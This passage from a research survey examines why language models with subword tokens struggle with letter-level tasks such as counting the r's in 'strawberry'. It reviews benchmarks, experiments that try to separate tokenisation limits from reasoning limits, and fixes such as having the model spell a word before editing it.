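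*CUTE* used the 1,000 most frequent English words of at least three letters. Edman and colleagues call this choice generous, because such words appear most often in training data. Each word was also likely to be a single token, and removing the words that a tokeniser did split changed the scores by less than one point on average. Vocabulary size had no visible effect either, but the models differed in too many other ways for this to be strong evidence.

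A model that answered "H-E-L-L-O" instead of "h e l l o" got no credit, so some scores are too low. In a Russian version, the gap between letter-level and word-level tasks was similar, but most of the models spelled much worse than in English.

All of these models date from 2023 and 2024, and none of them reasoned at length before answering. Their scores are therefore outdated, but the same pattern still appears in newly trained models that answer directly. In *Byte Language Models* (2026), models with subword tokens spelled at least 99% of random strings correctly but only 52% to 82% of ordinary words, and they swapped letters correctly at most 18% of the time. Byte-level models scored 99% or more on each of these tasks. On letter containment, where guessing gives 50%, the subword models scored 67% to 79%, which is only 0.34 to 0.57 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

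### TASE

*TASE* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026), an AAAI conference paper, covers more kinds of task and three writing systems, with 35,927 questions in English, Chinese and Korean. A program generated nearly all of the questions along with their correct answers. The ten tasks fall into two groups, "token awareness" and "structural understanding". The word "token" is a little misleading, because in *TASE* it usually means a word or a written character, not an item in a tokeniser's vocabulary.

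Structural understanding concerns the parts of a word or character. These parts are letters in English, radicals (the components of characters) in Chinese, and jamo (the letters that make up each syllable block) in Korean.

Zhao and colleagues tested more than 30 models and compared them with three native speakers of each language, who answered a sample of 200 questions per task type. The table gives percentage scores for the humans, OpenAI's reasoning model o3, which did best overall, and GPT-4.1, which doesn't reason at length before answering.

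| Task | Humans | o3 | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count how often an item occurs in a text | 89.1 | 96.4 | 58.2 |
| Count the items in a sentence, or write one of a set length | 98.2 | 93.7 | 20.3 |
| Find the one item that differs between two sets | 92.9 | 55.9 | 16.0 |
| Sort sentences by length | 96.1 | 89.8 | 24.7 |
| Reorder items so that no old neighbours stay together | 92.7 | 31.6 | 0.2 |
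| Count letters, radicals or jamo | 98.2 | 75.5 | 49.3 |
| Combine parts into a word or character, or take one apart | 97.6 | 85.2 | 52.8 |
| Recognise a character drawn as a grid of dots | 95.6 | 27.0 | 5.9 |
| Solve riddles about the form of words | 46.3 | 52.2 | 22.5 |
| Restore characters replaced by look-alikes | 85.9 | 48.9 | 24.0 |
| **Average** | **89.2** | **65.6** | **27.4** |

Humans led by 24 points on average, but o3 beat them at riddles and at counting how often an item occurs. Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 98.9% on the counting task. DeepSeek-R1, an open reasoning model, came second overall with 50.2%.

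Zhao and colleagues take the low scores for structural understanding as strong support for what they call "tokenizer blindness", the idea that subword tokens hide individual characters from models. This explanation fits some of the tasks better than others. To recognise a letter in a grid of dots, a model has to make out a shape, and knowing how words are spelled doesn't help. Radicals are also a doubtful case, because a computer normally stores a Chinese character as a single code that doesn't list its radicals. Even a model that read every character separately would have to learn them from elsewhere. O3's second-lowest score was on reordering, which doesn't depend on spelling, because the model only has to keep track of who stood next to whom. The TASE average therefore reflects several difficulties besides hidden letters.

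The models did best in English. O3 scored 86.7% in English, close to the human score of 91.5%, but only 69.1% in Chinese and 67.8% in Korean. Zhao and colleagues suggest this is because the models had more English training text and tokenisers cut Chinese and Korean in unhelpful places. O3's three scores average 74.6%, well above the 65.6% in the table, so the two sets of figures aren't directly comparable.

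They also compared several models with and without a prompt to reason step by step. The prompt raised the average score of o1-mini from 24.6% to 37.3% and that of GPT-3.5 Turbo from 12.8% to 18.5%, but Doubao-lite, a weak model from ByteDance, gained only 0.1 points. Writing out the steps seems to help only if the model can carry out each one. Reinforcement learning on generated examples of the same tasks also raised Qwen2.5-14B's score from 11.7% to 20.4%, above that of the 72-billion-parameter model in the same family.

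### SubTokenTest and practical tasks

Hou and colleagues built SubTokenTest around tasks where difficulty with letters could do real damage, since few people need a chatbot to swap two letters in a word. They kept the reasoning in each task as simple as they could. The ten tasks include encoding text in Morse code, translating between DNA strands, masking the middle digits of phone and credit card numbers, laying out tables, and reading trees, maps and game boards drawn with keyboard characters.

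Tokenisation can make text maps hard for a model to read. In a text version of Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes around a warehouse, each character stands for one square. A tokeniser may merge a box with the empty squares beside it. To work out which column the box is in, the model must know how many characters each earlier token in the row contains and where the box sits inside its own token. A model that misreads the map in this way may seem unable to plan. Tables cause similar trouble because the tokens for spaces and dividing lines don't line up with the cells.

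The test set has 1,700 questions. The table shows the larger models' scores out of 100. Each score is the percentage of correct answers, except for tables, where it is the percentage with correct alignment, and the last row, where it is F1. DeepSeek-R1, GPT-5 and o4-mini are reasoning models, and "low" and "high" are settings for how much o4-mini reasons.

| Task | DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek-R1 | GPT-4 | GPT-5 | o4-mini, low | o4-mini, high |
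|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rebuild text from a log of keystrokes | 0 | 94 | 0 | 100 | 95 | 98 |
| Encode and decode ciphers | 30 | 43 | 25 | 40 | 14 | 38 |
| Convert DNA, RNA and protein sequences | 77 | 85 | 32 | 97 | 86 | 98 |
| Restore text with look-alike characters | 70 | 77 | 79 | 91 | 20 | 47 |
| Mask private numbers | 54 | 96 | 59 | 98 | 86 | 88 |
| Align tables | 41 | 24 | 21 | 36 | 34 | 59 |
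| Read Sokoban maps | 79 | 99 | 48 | 98 | 74 | 89 |
| Find five in a row on a diagonal | 30 | 81 | 34 | 94 | 42 | 97 |
| Find differences between two character pictures | 7 | 97 | 4 | 98 | 58 | 95 |

DeepSeek-V3 and R1 offer the best comparison of performance with and without reasoning, because R1 is a reasoning model built on the same base as V3. V3 failed almost completely on the keystroke logs and the character pictures, while R1's reasoning brought its scores close to perfect. However, R1 spells out each token before answering, so it used about 2,100 tokens per answer on the keystroke tasks, compared with 21 for V3.

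Ciphers and tables stayed difficult even for the reasoning models. GPT-5 got only 40% of the cipher answers completely right, but its answers were on average 96% similar to the correct ones. In a long answer, even a small error rate per character often leaves at least one mistake. R1 did worse than V3 at aligning tables, which requires writing exactly the right number of spaces in every cell.

At its low reasoning setting, o4-mini's score for diagonals on the game board fell from 97% to 42%, but its keystroke score fell by only three points. Smaller models did badly with or without reasoning. None of the four Qwen-based models, which have 7 or 32 billion parameters, rebuilt a single text from keystrokes, although the 32-billion-parameter reasoning version correctly answered 80% of the questions about FrozenLake, another map game.

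Hou and colleagues also tested whether more reasoning always helps. They gave a 7-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 a fixed reasoning budget on the DNA, RNA and protein task, cutting off its reasoning when it ran over and adding the word "Wait" when it was about to end early. Its answers improved as the budget grew, levelled off between about 1,000 and 2,000 tokens, and then got worse. But this model never got a completely correct answer on that task in the main test, so the result may not apply to models that can do the task. DeepSeek-R1 itself sometimes repeated the same reasoning, using over 12,000 tokens on splitting up one row of a game board.

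Another experiment used a linear probe on Qwen2.5-7B's activations at the last token of a string to predict how often each character occurred in the whole string. The probe did poorly at the embedding layer, where the last token has no information from earlier tokens, but improved sharply within two or three layers. It was more accurate on normal words than on words with typos, and least accurate on random letters.

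This result is compatible with *CUTE*, even though random strings were easier than words there. A random string is split into more tokens than a word, and the probe read only the last token. The probe can succeed only if the model has gathered the letters at that token, but the model can delete or swap letters without gathering them there.

### The strawberry question

The best-known test of letter-level ability is the question "How many r's are in strawberry?", which became popular in 2024, when leading chatbots often answered two. Dataconomy (2025) reported in December that GPT-5.2 still answered two, while Claude, Gemini, Grok, Qwen, Perplexity and Microsoft's Copilot answered three. The article attributes the correct answers to different tokenisers, but that is unlikely to be the whole explanation, since Copilot relies on OpenAI's models.

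On 28 April 2026, the official ChatGPT account announced that "at long last" the system could count the r's in "strawberry". TechRadar (2026) reported that users soon found it failed on "cranberry". "Cranberry" also has three r's, so a model that had only learned to answer "three" would have passed. OpenAI may have fixed the answer for "strawberry" without improving the general skill, or the system may have been unreliable, and single answers aren't enough to tell which.

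GPT-5.5, Grok 4.3 and Gemini 3.5 Flash all answer correctly in Opper's *How many r are in strawberry?*, a small poll of models. The question is now almost useless as a test, because its answer is widely available online and a random guess between one and three is right a third of the time. Products still make mistakes on other words, but these can depend on which model the product uses, as with the voice mode that miscounted letters in "seventeen".

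### What current models can do

The newest models in *TASE* and *SubTokenTest* are from 2025, so even the best scores in them are out of date. GPT-5 had nearly solved several of the tasks, scoring between 97% and 100% on keystroke logs, biological sequences, number masking and maps, with an F1 of 0.98 on character pictures. Most of the models in *CUTE* could already spell out a common English word easily. Some letter tasks are now nearly solved for mid-sized open models too. *SyntaxBench* (Larni, Nahed and colleagues, October 2026) found that most models with 27 billion parameters or more scored at least 90% on checking for a letter, recognising palindromes and giving the length of a string.

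Word counting has reached a similar level. On NC-Bench's *Word Counting* leaderboard, Gemini 3.1 Pro scores 99.6% and Claude Opus 4.6, with reasoning on, scores 94.7%. By contrast, Datta and colleagues found that small models score near chance when they must count letters in a single step.

The most recent figures for frontier models come from a task that involves counting but no spelling. In *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models*, Dai and Fan (2026) gave 205 models rows of identical items, such as the letter "a" repeated and separated by commas, and asked how many items there were. They turned off all tools so the models couldn't run code. They estimated each model's counting capacity, which is the length up to which it gives the exact number more often than not.

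| Model | Reasoning | Counting capacity |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | on | 627 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | on | 352 |
| Claude Fable 5 | default | 317 |
| Claude Opus 5 | on | 132 |
| Claude Opus 5 | off | 179 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | on | 96 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | off | 94 |
| Median of all measurements with a clear limit | | 50 |

An older model holds the record. Dai and Fan tested 77 models with and without reasoning, and the median gain from reasoning was zero. They argue that reasoning can't help much because the items are identical, so a model that writes down a running total halfway through has no way to match that total to a particular item.

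Counting capacity also depends on how the items are written. One frontier model counted a's up to 89 when commas separated them, but only up to 19 when section signs did. Across 16 models and 11 formats, however, the model explained 77% of the variation in capacity and the format explained only 6%.

An English word rarely has more than 20 letters, far below the capacity of any frontier model in the table, so a frontier model that miscounts the letters of a single word is unlikely to have failed because the word was too long. These models may still miscount when the letters to count are mixed with others, as the r's in "strawberry" are. In six open models with 20 to 120 billion parameters, accuracy fell to between 10% and 48% when the items to count were scattered among others and the model had to answer immediately, even at counts it normally managed easily.

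Length is an obstacle in the hardest task in *SyntaxBench*. The model receives a document of 200 to 500 words and two character positions, and must copy the text between them. The English documents average 2,128 characters, so many of the positions lie beyond even the record of 627. The best open model found the right text only 6.75% of the time.

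## Telling a tokenisation limit from a reasoning limit

To count the r's in "strawberry", a model has to know how many r's each token contains and then add the numbers up. GPT-4o's tokeniser cuts the word into st + raw + berry. If r(x) is the number of r's in a string x, the sum is

r(strawberry) = r(st) + r(raw) + r(berry) = 0 + 1 + 2 = 3

When asked how many r's are in "strawberry", a model will answer 2 if it has learned that the token "berry" contains an r, but not that it contains two. It may also answer 2 if it knows the count for each of the word's three tokens but loses track while adding them. The same wrong answer can therefore come from a tokenisation limit, as in the first case, or a reasoning limit, as in the second.

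Researchers can try to separate the two by changing the test and seeing what happens to the errors:

| Change | If hidden letters cause the errors | If counting causes the errors |
|---|---|---|
| Put a separator between the letters | Most errors disappear | Errors remain |
| Cut the same word into different tokens | Accuracy changes | Accuracy stays the same |
| Replace English words with random strings of equal length | Accuracy rises, because the tokens are shorter | Accuracy stays the same |
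| Compare short and long tokens in words of equal length | Long tokens bring more errors | No difference |
| Use a script whose characters the tokeniser never joins | Accuracy is much higher | Accuracy is about the same |

These predictions assume that only one of the causes is present. Suppose a model has learned the spellings of only half the words, and counts letters correctly in 10% of those. It will get 5% of the answers right. Making every letter visible raises this to only 10%, so a researcher could easily conclude that tokenisation hardly matters, even though it hid the letters of half the words.

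Asking the model to reason before it answers doesn't separate the causes either. A model that reasons about a word usually spells it out first, which makes the letters visible, and then counts in small steps. If the errors disappear, either change could be responsible.

### Opposite results from 2024

Studies from late 2024 disagree about how much tokens matter for counting. Zhang, Cao and You (2024), in *Counting Ability of Large Language Models and Impact of Tokenization*, found that segmentation makes an enormous difference. Xu and Ma (2024), in *LLM The Genius Paradox*, and Fu, Ferrando and colleagues (2024), in *Why Do Large Language Models (LLMs) Struggle to Count Letters?*, found that it makes little. Their designs were very different:

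| | Zhang and colleagues | Xu and Ma | Fu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | Random strings of two letters, 10 to 40 long | 500 English words | 10,000 words from a list based on web text |
| Models | GPT-4o mini, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | GPT-4o and eight open models | GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and six open models |
| Task | Count one letter | Count one letter, plus three related tasks | Count every letter in the word |
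| What varied | Separators, and whether the model wrote out its steps | Separators, and forced single-letter tokens | Natural differences between words |
| Main result | With written steps, separating the letters raised accuracy from 2.0% to 56.1% on long strings | No consistent gain from visible letters | Errors correlated 0.45 to 0.72 with repeated letters and 0.14 to 0.30 with the number of tokens |

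### Separating the letters

Zhang and colleagues wrote each string in four ways. In plain text, the tokeniser joins two to four letters into one token. Spaces or commas keep the letters in different tokens, although the separator often becomes part of the letter's token. Putting each letter in quotation marks, separated by commas, gives every letter its own token with nothing attached. They required the model either to answer at once or to write down a running count as it went through the string, and they turned off its tools so that it couldn't run code.

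The table shows how often GPT-4o mini gave the right number of a's, as a percentage of 1,000 strings of a's and b's.

| Format | 10–20 letters, no steps | 10–20 letters, steps | 30–40 letters, no steps | 30–40 letters, steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 30.1 | 45.7 | 6.4 | 2.0 |
| Spaces | 46.2 | 58.4 | 7.5 | 10.9 |
| Commas | 56.0 | 55.4 | 10.2 | 28.1 |
| Quotation marks and commas | 50.7 | 96.8 | 7.9 | 56.1 |

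On the long strings, making the letters visible without having the model write out its steps raised accuracy only from 6.4% to 7.9%, and having it write out its steps without visible letters lowered accuracy to 2.0%. Doing both raised it to 56.1%. The model therefore faced both limits, and removing only one would not have revealed the other. On the short strings, visible letters helped even when the model had to answer immediately.

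The model's errors on long plain strings were all undercounts, as we would expect if it overlooked letters inside tokens such as "abaa". When each letter had its own token, the remaining errors were smaller, mostly undercounts of one to three letters.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet also did better with separators. On the long strings, its accuracy with written steps rose from 50.6% in plain text to 91.4% with commas. The quotation marks gave 87.3%, and Zhang and colleagues suspect that the extra tokens made its reasoning so long that it lost track.

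Tokenisation can't explain all of the difficulty models have with counting letters. In strings of 80 to 100 letters drawn equally from z, b, r and e, with each letter as a separate token, GPT-4o mini counted z's correctly 61.6% of the time but e's only 51.9%. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a common letter's embedding carries more unrelated information, because the letter has more uses in ordinary text.

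Separators change the tokens, but they also make the input longer and more like a list, which may itself encourage item-by-item counting. The strings are also unlike real words. "Berry" appears in the training data in many contexts that give evidence of its spelling, while "abaa" probably appears very rarely. The experiment therefore shows that hiding letters inside tokens can cause miscounts, but it probably overstates how often this happens with ordinary words.

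Xu and Ma used real words and got a different result. GPT-4o answered 82.4% of their letter-counting questions correctly, and the open models between 27% and 61%. Adding dashes, spaces or commas between the letters did not consistently improve the results and sometimes made them worse.

When Xu and Ma asked the models to reason first, GPT-4o came close to 100% accuracy. They conclude that models have the necessary knowledge and mainly need to reason before answering. The result shows that GPT-4o had learned how the words were spelled. But tokenisation may still have contributed to the earlier errors by hiding the letters, because reasoning first also let the model write those letters out.

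### Same letters, different tokens

Xu and Ma also ran a version without separators, in which they split the word in question into single-letter tokens and tokenised the rest of the prompt normally. This is a cleaner test than adding commas because it changes only the segmentation, but it still brought no consistent gain.

But the unusual segmentation is itself a confound. During training, a model almost always receives "strawberry" in its usual tokens, so it gets little training on the word split into ten single-letter tokens. The harm from this unfamiliar input could cancel out the benefit of having separate letters, leaving the score about the same.

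Fu and colleagues compared words that differ naturally. They asked models to count each letter in a word and marked the whole word wrong if any count was wrong. GPT-4o failed on 17% of the words, and four models with 7 to 11 billion parameters failed on 63% to 74%. The failure rate was almost unaffected by how common the word or its tokens were.

Repeated letters affected accuracy the most. Fu and colleagues measured repetition as the number of letters in a word minus the number of distinct letters, which is 10 − 8 = 2 for "strawberry". The models were usually right about letters that occur once and seldom listed letters that weren't in the word, but they made far more errors on letters that occur twice or more.

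A tokenisation limit could produce this pattern if models encode which letters a token contains but not how many of each. Fu and colleagues therefore looked at letters that occur exactly twice in a word. Sometimes both copies are in one token, like the r's in "berry", and sometimes they are in different tokens. When they are in different tokens, the model only has to encode that each token contains the letter and then add one and one. Error rates were similar in both cases, which suggests that the problem is the counting.

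A wrong letter count could also come from a default answer of "1", since most letters that appear in a word appear only once. Datta and colleagues found such default answers in small models. A default like this would produce similar error rates however the tokeniser split the word.

The answer format also limits what the study can show about hidden letters. The model had to list each letter with its count, so it partly spelled the word while answering. The prompt's example list for "strawberry" was faulty because it left out the t.

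The weak correlation with the number of tokens doesn't mean that hidden letters have no effect, because two opposing effects can cancel each other out. When a word has more tokens, each token tends to hide fewer letters, which should make counting easier. But words with more tokens are usually longer and need more additions, which should make counting harder.

The studies therefore conflict less than their conclusions suggest. Zhang and colleagues found their largest gains on long, meaningless strings when the model wrote out its steps, while Xu and Ma tested visible letters on short, familiar words without asking for steps, so both results can be true.

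### Why counting is hard even with visible letters

GPT-4o mini scored 7.9% on long strings with separate letters, so access to individual letters isn't enough. *When Can Transformers Count to n?* (Yehudai, Kaplan and colleagues, 2024) explains part of the difficulty mathematically for transformers, the layered design that T5 and most current language models share. In each layer, attention lets a position take a weighted average of information from other positions.

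Averages are enough for counting if every symbol has its own dimension in the embedding. Take the sequence a a b b a c c d a. If "a" is (1, 0, 0, 0), "b" is (0, 1, 0, 0) and so on, the average of the nine embeddings is

(4/9, 2/9, 2/9, 1/9)

A model that is also given the sequence length can multiply the averages by nine to get a count of four a's. It needs the length because repeating the sequence would leave the averages unchanged. One layer is enough for this method, but the embedding must have at least as many dimensions as there are symbols.

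With more symbols than dimensions, the embeddings can't all be at right angles to each other, so every b slightly raises or lowers the apparent number of a's. Yehudai and colleagues prove that if there are at least twice as many symbols as dimensions, this method's error on some sequences grows at least as fast as the square root of their length.

Another method works with far fewer dimensions. The model can attend only to the copies of the symbol it is counting and weight them equally, so each of c copies gets a weight of 1/c. It must then convert 1/c back into c. This is easy for small counts, since 1/2 and 1/3 differ by 0.17, but 1/19 and 1/20 differ by less than 0.003. To tell such close values apart, the part of the network that does the conversion must grow in proportion to the longest sequence it has to handle.

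A further result covers models with any number of layers. It considers sequences of N copies of one symbol, followed by a symbol to count, and gives a minimum error for at least one of them:

error ≥ N/2 − (H × K₁ × K₂)ᴸ × R / (m^(1/d) − 1)

Here m is the number of symbols, d the number of dimensions, L the number of layers and H the number of attention heads per layer. R limits the size of the embeddings, while K₁ and K₂ limit how much the parts of a layer can magnify a difference. When many symbols share a few dimensions, two of them must have very similar embeddings. Suppose two inputs end in the same one of these symbols, and the task is to count how often it appears. If N copies of that symbol come before it, the count is about N, but if N copies of the other symbol do, the count is about zero. A network that can magnify small differences only to a limited degree will produce similar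 outputs for both inputs, so it must get at least one badly wrong.

This result depends on the limits on the weights, and it rules out little for realistic models. With a vocabulary of 32,000, 768 dimensions, 12 layers and 12 heads, and with K₁, K₂ and R all set to one for illustration, the term after the minus sign is about 6.6 × 10¹⁴. The formula then guarantees an error only for sequences of more than a quadrillion symbols. The result also doesn't cover a model that writes out intermediate steps, because such a model can store its progress in the text.

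Even T5-base has enough dimensions, in principle, to count separated letters exactly. It has 768, and English has 26 letters, so each letter could have its own. Xu and Ma's results fit this. GPT-4o and Llama 3 did about equally well however many different letters a word contained, as long as its total length stayed fixed. When the total length varied, accuracy fell beyond about ten letters.

In practice, the difficulty seems to be learning a method that works at every length. Yehudai and colleagues trained small transformers to count in sequences of 50 symbols, and their errors rose steeply on longer ones. They also tested four language models with 2 to 4 billion parameters, which had to give the count without writing out steps. Gemma 2 and Llama 3.2 got much worse as the sequences grew. Qwen 2.5 and Phi 3.5, which were trained on far more code, mathematics or artificial logic problems, did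 much better, although their errors also increased. Gemma 2 still did poorly when it wrote out its steps, and it sometimes inserted items that weren't in the sequence.

### Token length and the position of a letter

Uzan and Pinter object that separators add noise, lengthen the input and make it unlike the model's training text. In *CHARBENCH* (2026), they leave the words unchanged and look for patterns in a very large set of answers. They sampled 175,000 strings from ordinary text, spread evenly over lengths of 4 to 10 characters, and tested seven models that don't reason at length, including GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.1 405B.

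The models had to count a given letter, count the distinct letters, or give the position of a letter's first or last occurrence. The table shows average accuracy and the average correlation between answering correctly and each of several properties of the question. A negative correlation means that models did worse when the property was larger.

| Task | Accuracy | Word length | True answer | Number of tokens | Letters per token | Length of the token with the letter |
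|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Count a letter | 77.3% | −0.21 | −0.31 | −0.05 | −0.14 | – |
| Count distinct letters | 48.0% | −0.38 | −0.23 | −0.14 | −0.22 | – |
| Find the first occurrence | 43.6% | −0.19 | −0.31 | 0.00 | −0.16 | −0.23 |
| Find the last occurrence | 32.4% | −0.19 | 0.07 | −0.04 | −0.13 | −0.15 |

When models counted a letter in a word, their accuracy depended on the word's length and the true count, and hardly on the number of tokens. This supports Fu and colleagues' view that the counting itself is the main obstacle. But accuracy had a correlation of −0.14 with the number of letters per token, which is a better measure of how much spelling the tokens hide. Hidden letters may therefore make counting harder, although word length could explain some of this correlation because longer words also tend to have longer tokens.

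Tokens seem to matter more for locating a letter. The models gave the wrong position more often when the letter first occurred in a longer token. For GPT-4o, token length had the strongest correlation with accuracy, at about −0.25, compared with −0.17 for the letter's position. This is consistent with earlier probing results, which showed that embeddings encode which letters a token contains more clearly than their order.

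A correlation of −0.23 is modest, accounting for only about 5% of the variation in whether an answer is right. It also doesn't fully separate token length from word length, because only long words can contain long tokens.

GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini use the same tokeniser, yet GPT-4o found the last occurrence 63.1% of the time and GPT-4o mini only 27.1%, so the gap can't come from a difference in tokens. The larger model may have learned more about the spelling of its tokens, or it may be better at working out positions.

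### English words and random strings

Using random strings shortens the tokens without adding separators. In *SyntaxBench*, Larni and colleagues paired English words with random strings of the same length for their five main tasks. The English words averaged 3.17 letters per token and the random strings 1.89. If models make errors because tokens hide letters, they should do better on the random strings.

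Larni and colleagues compared results on English and random text in 197 combinations of model, task and settings. After they corrected for multiple tests, 25 differences were significant, and random strings were easier in 23 of them. For example, when Qwen3.5-9B had to give the length of a string after seeing four solved examples, it was right for 79% of the English words and 97% of the random strings. The English words and random strings were matched for length, so the difference can't be explained by the English words being longer.

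The other 172 comparisons showed no significant difference. Many of them left little room for one because accuracy was close to 100%, or close to zero in the task of copying text between two positions.

Larni and colleagues attribute the gap to tokenisation. They sorted the words in the string-length task by their number of tokens. Without examples or thinking, accuracy fell from 97.7% for English words with one token to 46.2% for those with six or more. With thinking on, it fell from 100% to 75%.

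This evidence doesn't establish the cause, because English words with more tokens are also longer. A six-token word might have 15 or 20 letters, so accuracy may fall simply because that many letters are hard to count. Hidden letters alone also don't easily explain the results for one-token words. The models almost always gave the right length for these words, even though a single token hides every letter. They may have memorised the lengths of common words.

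The model did better on random strings than on English words with the same number of tokens, but this comparison has the same flaw in reverse, because the English words are longer. On average, four tokens hold about 13 letters of English but fewer than 8 letters of a random string, so the English words would be harder even if the model had access to every letter.

Larni and colleagues also attributed individual errors to tokens with several letters. For example, Gemma4-31B counted 14 letters in "osphresiology", which has 13 and splits into osph + res + iology. But almost every English word contains a token with several letters, so such tokens would appear in most errors whatever the cause. A better test would compare English words of the same length, say ten letters, that the tokeniser splits into one, two or four tokens.

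The length-matched comparison is therefore the best evidence in the study, but random strings differ from words in familiarity as well as tokenisation. A model may predict the length of a familiar word from memory but process an unfamiliar string piece by piece.

Thinking also had mixed effects in *SyntaxBench*. Qwen3.6-27B gave the right length for all 400 strings with thinking on and four examples in the prompt. But in the same setting, thinking lowered its accuracy on palindromes, words that read the same in both directions, from 95.2% to 88.6%. Almost all of the loss was on true palindromes, which it recognised 91% of the time without thinking and 77% with it. Without examples, thinking raised palindrome accuracy from 91.9% to 95.5%. An error that persists with thinking on therefore isn't proof of a reasoning limit, since the extra text can introduce new mistakes.

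### A script with almost no merged tokens

Amharic, an Ethiopian language, provides something close to a natural experiment. Its script is so rare in training data that tokenisers have hardly any merged tokens for it and usually split each character into three bytes, while an average English token covers about three letters. In *EXECUTE*, Edman, Schmid and Fraser (2025) extended their CUTE benchmark to eight languages, including Amharic, and tested models with 7 to 70 billion parameters.

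They also made two artificial versions of English. One replaced the Latin letters with Amharic characters, so the model received each character separately but couldn't easily recognise the words. The other kept the Latin letters but made the tokeniser split the text into single bytes, one per letter. The table shows the accuracy of Llama 3.3 (70 billion parameters).

| Task | Amharic | Normal English | English in Amharic characters | English in single bytes |
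|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spell a word | 96.3 | 99.5 | 100.0 | 85.0 |
| Insert a letter | 97.8 | 13.5 | 98.6 | 20.9 |
| Delete a letter | 97.6 | 67.5 | 98.9 | 78.8 |
| Replace a letter | 96.6 | 51.4 | 95.5 | 61.5 |
| Swap two letters | 93.7 | 12.7 | 98.3 | 29.0 |
| Insert a word | 92.8 | 96.6 | 97.1 | 1.4 |
| Average of all 12 tasks | 96.4 | 75.2 | 98.0 | 39.4 |

Llama 3.3 inserts letters almost perfectly in Amharic, and it did just as well in Tamazight and Santali, two other languages with rare scripts, averaging 95.6% and 95.2%. So it can carry out the operation, yet it fails at letter insertion most of the time in English. It inserts words almost perfectly in English, which shows, like the word-level control in *CUTE*, that it can follow the instruction. The English failures therefore look much more like a tokenisation limit than a reasoning limit.

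But the single-byte version of English complicates this explanation. It makes every letter visible, yet raised the score for inserting letters only from 13.5% to 20.9%. Edman and colleagues suggest that models are biased towards producing real words and normal sentences, and that this bias disappears when they have learned little of the language. English in Amharic characters would then be easy because it makes the letters visible and also removes the bias.

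The single-byte test also has a problem, because the unusual input disrupted more than the model's handling of letters. The output often contained random capitals, extra spaces or endless repetition, and the model's score for inserting words fell from 96.6% to 1.4%. This disruption may have hidden some of the benefit of giving the model separate letters.

The Amharic advantage also varies between models. Gemma 2 with 9 billion parameters averaged 80.5% in Amharic and 64.8% in English, but Qwen 2.5 with 7 billion averaged 41.9% in Amharic and 62.1% in English. Splitting text into separate characters doesn't help a model that can't work with them. *Toppling the Hierarchy in Byte-level Language Modeling* (Edman and Fraser, 2026), by two of the same researchers, again suggests that the lack of merged tokens explains the high Amharic scores. It also compares byte and subword models trained on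 the same text, which gives a more controlled comparison.

The Amharic results in *EXECUTE* are good evidence that hidden letters limit insertion and swapping in English, but they don't show why models miscount, because none of the tasks requires counting. For example, a model can insert a letter after every e by going through the word from left to right, without keeping a total.

### Models rebuild words from separate letters

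Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) found in *Word Recovery in Large Language Models Enables Character-Level Tokenization Robustness* that models put words back together internally when they receive a question as single-letter tokens. This gives reason to doubt the assumption behind all the tests with separated letters, that a model will use the letters if it receives them.

Yang and colleagues tested Gemma-2-9B, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.2-3B on multiple-choice questions about science and everyday knowledge. They split each question into single characters and compared each model's hidden states at every layer with its embedding table. They counted a word's usual token as recovered if it was among the five closest matches at any position. At the best layer, Gemma recovered about 96% of the original tokens, Llama 56% to 71% and Qwen 51% to 55%.

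The models also depended on the rebuilt words. When Yang and colleagues removed the part of the model's activations that corresponded to a recovered token, from an early layer onwards, accuracy on the questions fell substantially. Removing it in later layers did little harm, presumably because the model had already used the word. Blocking attention between the letters of the same token in the first five layers also made recovery less successful.

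This casts doubt on another of Xu and Ma's arguments. They found that models could still judge whether a film review was positive when it was given letter by letter, and took this as evidence that models can reason about characters. But a model that rebuilds the words can judge the review from those, without reasoning about the letters.

It may also explain the conflicting results of the separated-letter test. If a model turns s-t-r-a-w-b-e-r-r-y back into its usual tokens, it may answer from those, which hide the letters again. Separating the letters helped a great deal with Zhang and colleagues' strings of a's and b's, which contain no words to rebuild, but brought no consistent gain with Xu and Ma's real words. In *EXECUTE*, English in Amharic characters was easy, while English in single Latin letters remained hard.

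This explanation is still a guess, because Yang and colleagues tested questions about meaning, not letter tasks. They also put no separators between letters, and commas or quotation marks might make a word harder to rebuild. Even after a model has rebuilt a word, it may still have access to the separate letters at their original positions.

When a test uses familiar words, a model's failure to improve with separated letters is therefore weak evidence against a tokenisation limit. Repeating the word-recovery analysis on a counting task would show whether models rebuild the word more often when they miscount. Meaningless strings avoid the problem, but they prevent a model from using the knowledge of spelling it would normally use.

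## Fixes that keep subword tokens

Developers can improve a model's handling of letters without giving up subword tokens. They can change how the model answers, how they split its training text into tokens, or how they build its internal representations. Each fix can also help identify the cause of the errors, because giving the model the letters it lacks tests a different explanation from having it practise using them or passing the task to another program.

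### Writing the letters out first

The cheapest fix is to have the model spell the word before doing anything else with it. Suppose the task is to reverse "petals", which the invented vocabulary cuts into petal + s. To answer at once, the model would have to choose tokens that spell "slatep" when the only letter it has received separately is the s. If it spells the word first, the task becomes a series of easier steps:

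1. Spell the word: p e t a l s.
2. Copy the letters from last to first: s l a t e p.
3. Join them: slatep.

Only the first step requires the model to know which letters "petal" contains. The second is like reversing the words of a sentence, and the third requires the model to know which tokens spell the new string.

A mistake in the first step carries through to the others. If the model misspells the word as "p e d a l s", it will then write "s l a d e p" and "sladep", even if it does both later steps correctly. Checking the answer against the written letters won't reveal the mistake, because they contain it too. Spelling accuracy therefore limits the accuracy of the whole procedure. A model that gets each letter right 98% of the time, with independent errors, will spell only 89% of six-letter words correctly.

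*Enhancing LLM Character-Level Manipulation via Divide and Conquer* (Xiong, Cai and colleagues, 2025) tested this approach on the 1,000 most frequent English words. The models had to spell each word, edit the separate letters and join them again. The table shows how often they correctly inserted one letter after every occurrence of another using this method, a prompt with four solved examples, or a prompt that only asked for step-by-step reasoning.

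| Model | Four examples | Step by step | Spell, edit, join |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 16.2% | 5.0% | 89.8% |
| GPT-4o mini | 40.4% | 46.2% | 81.3% |
| Llama 3 8B | 7.1% | 12.4% | 63.8% |
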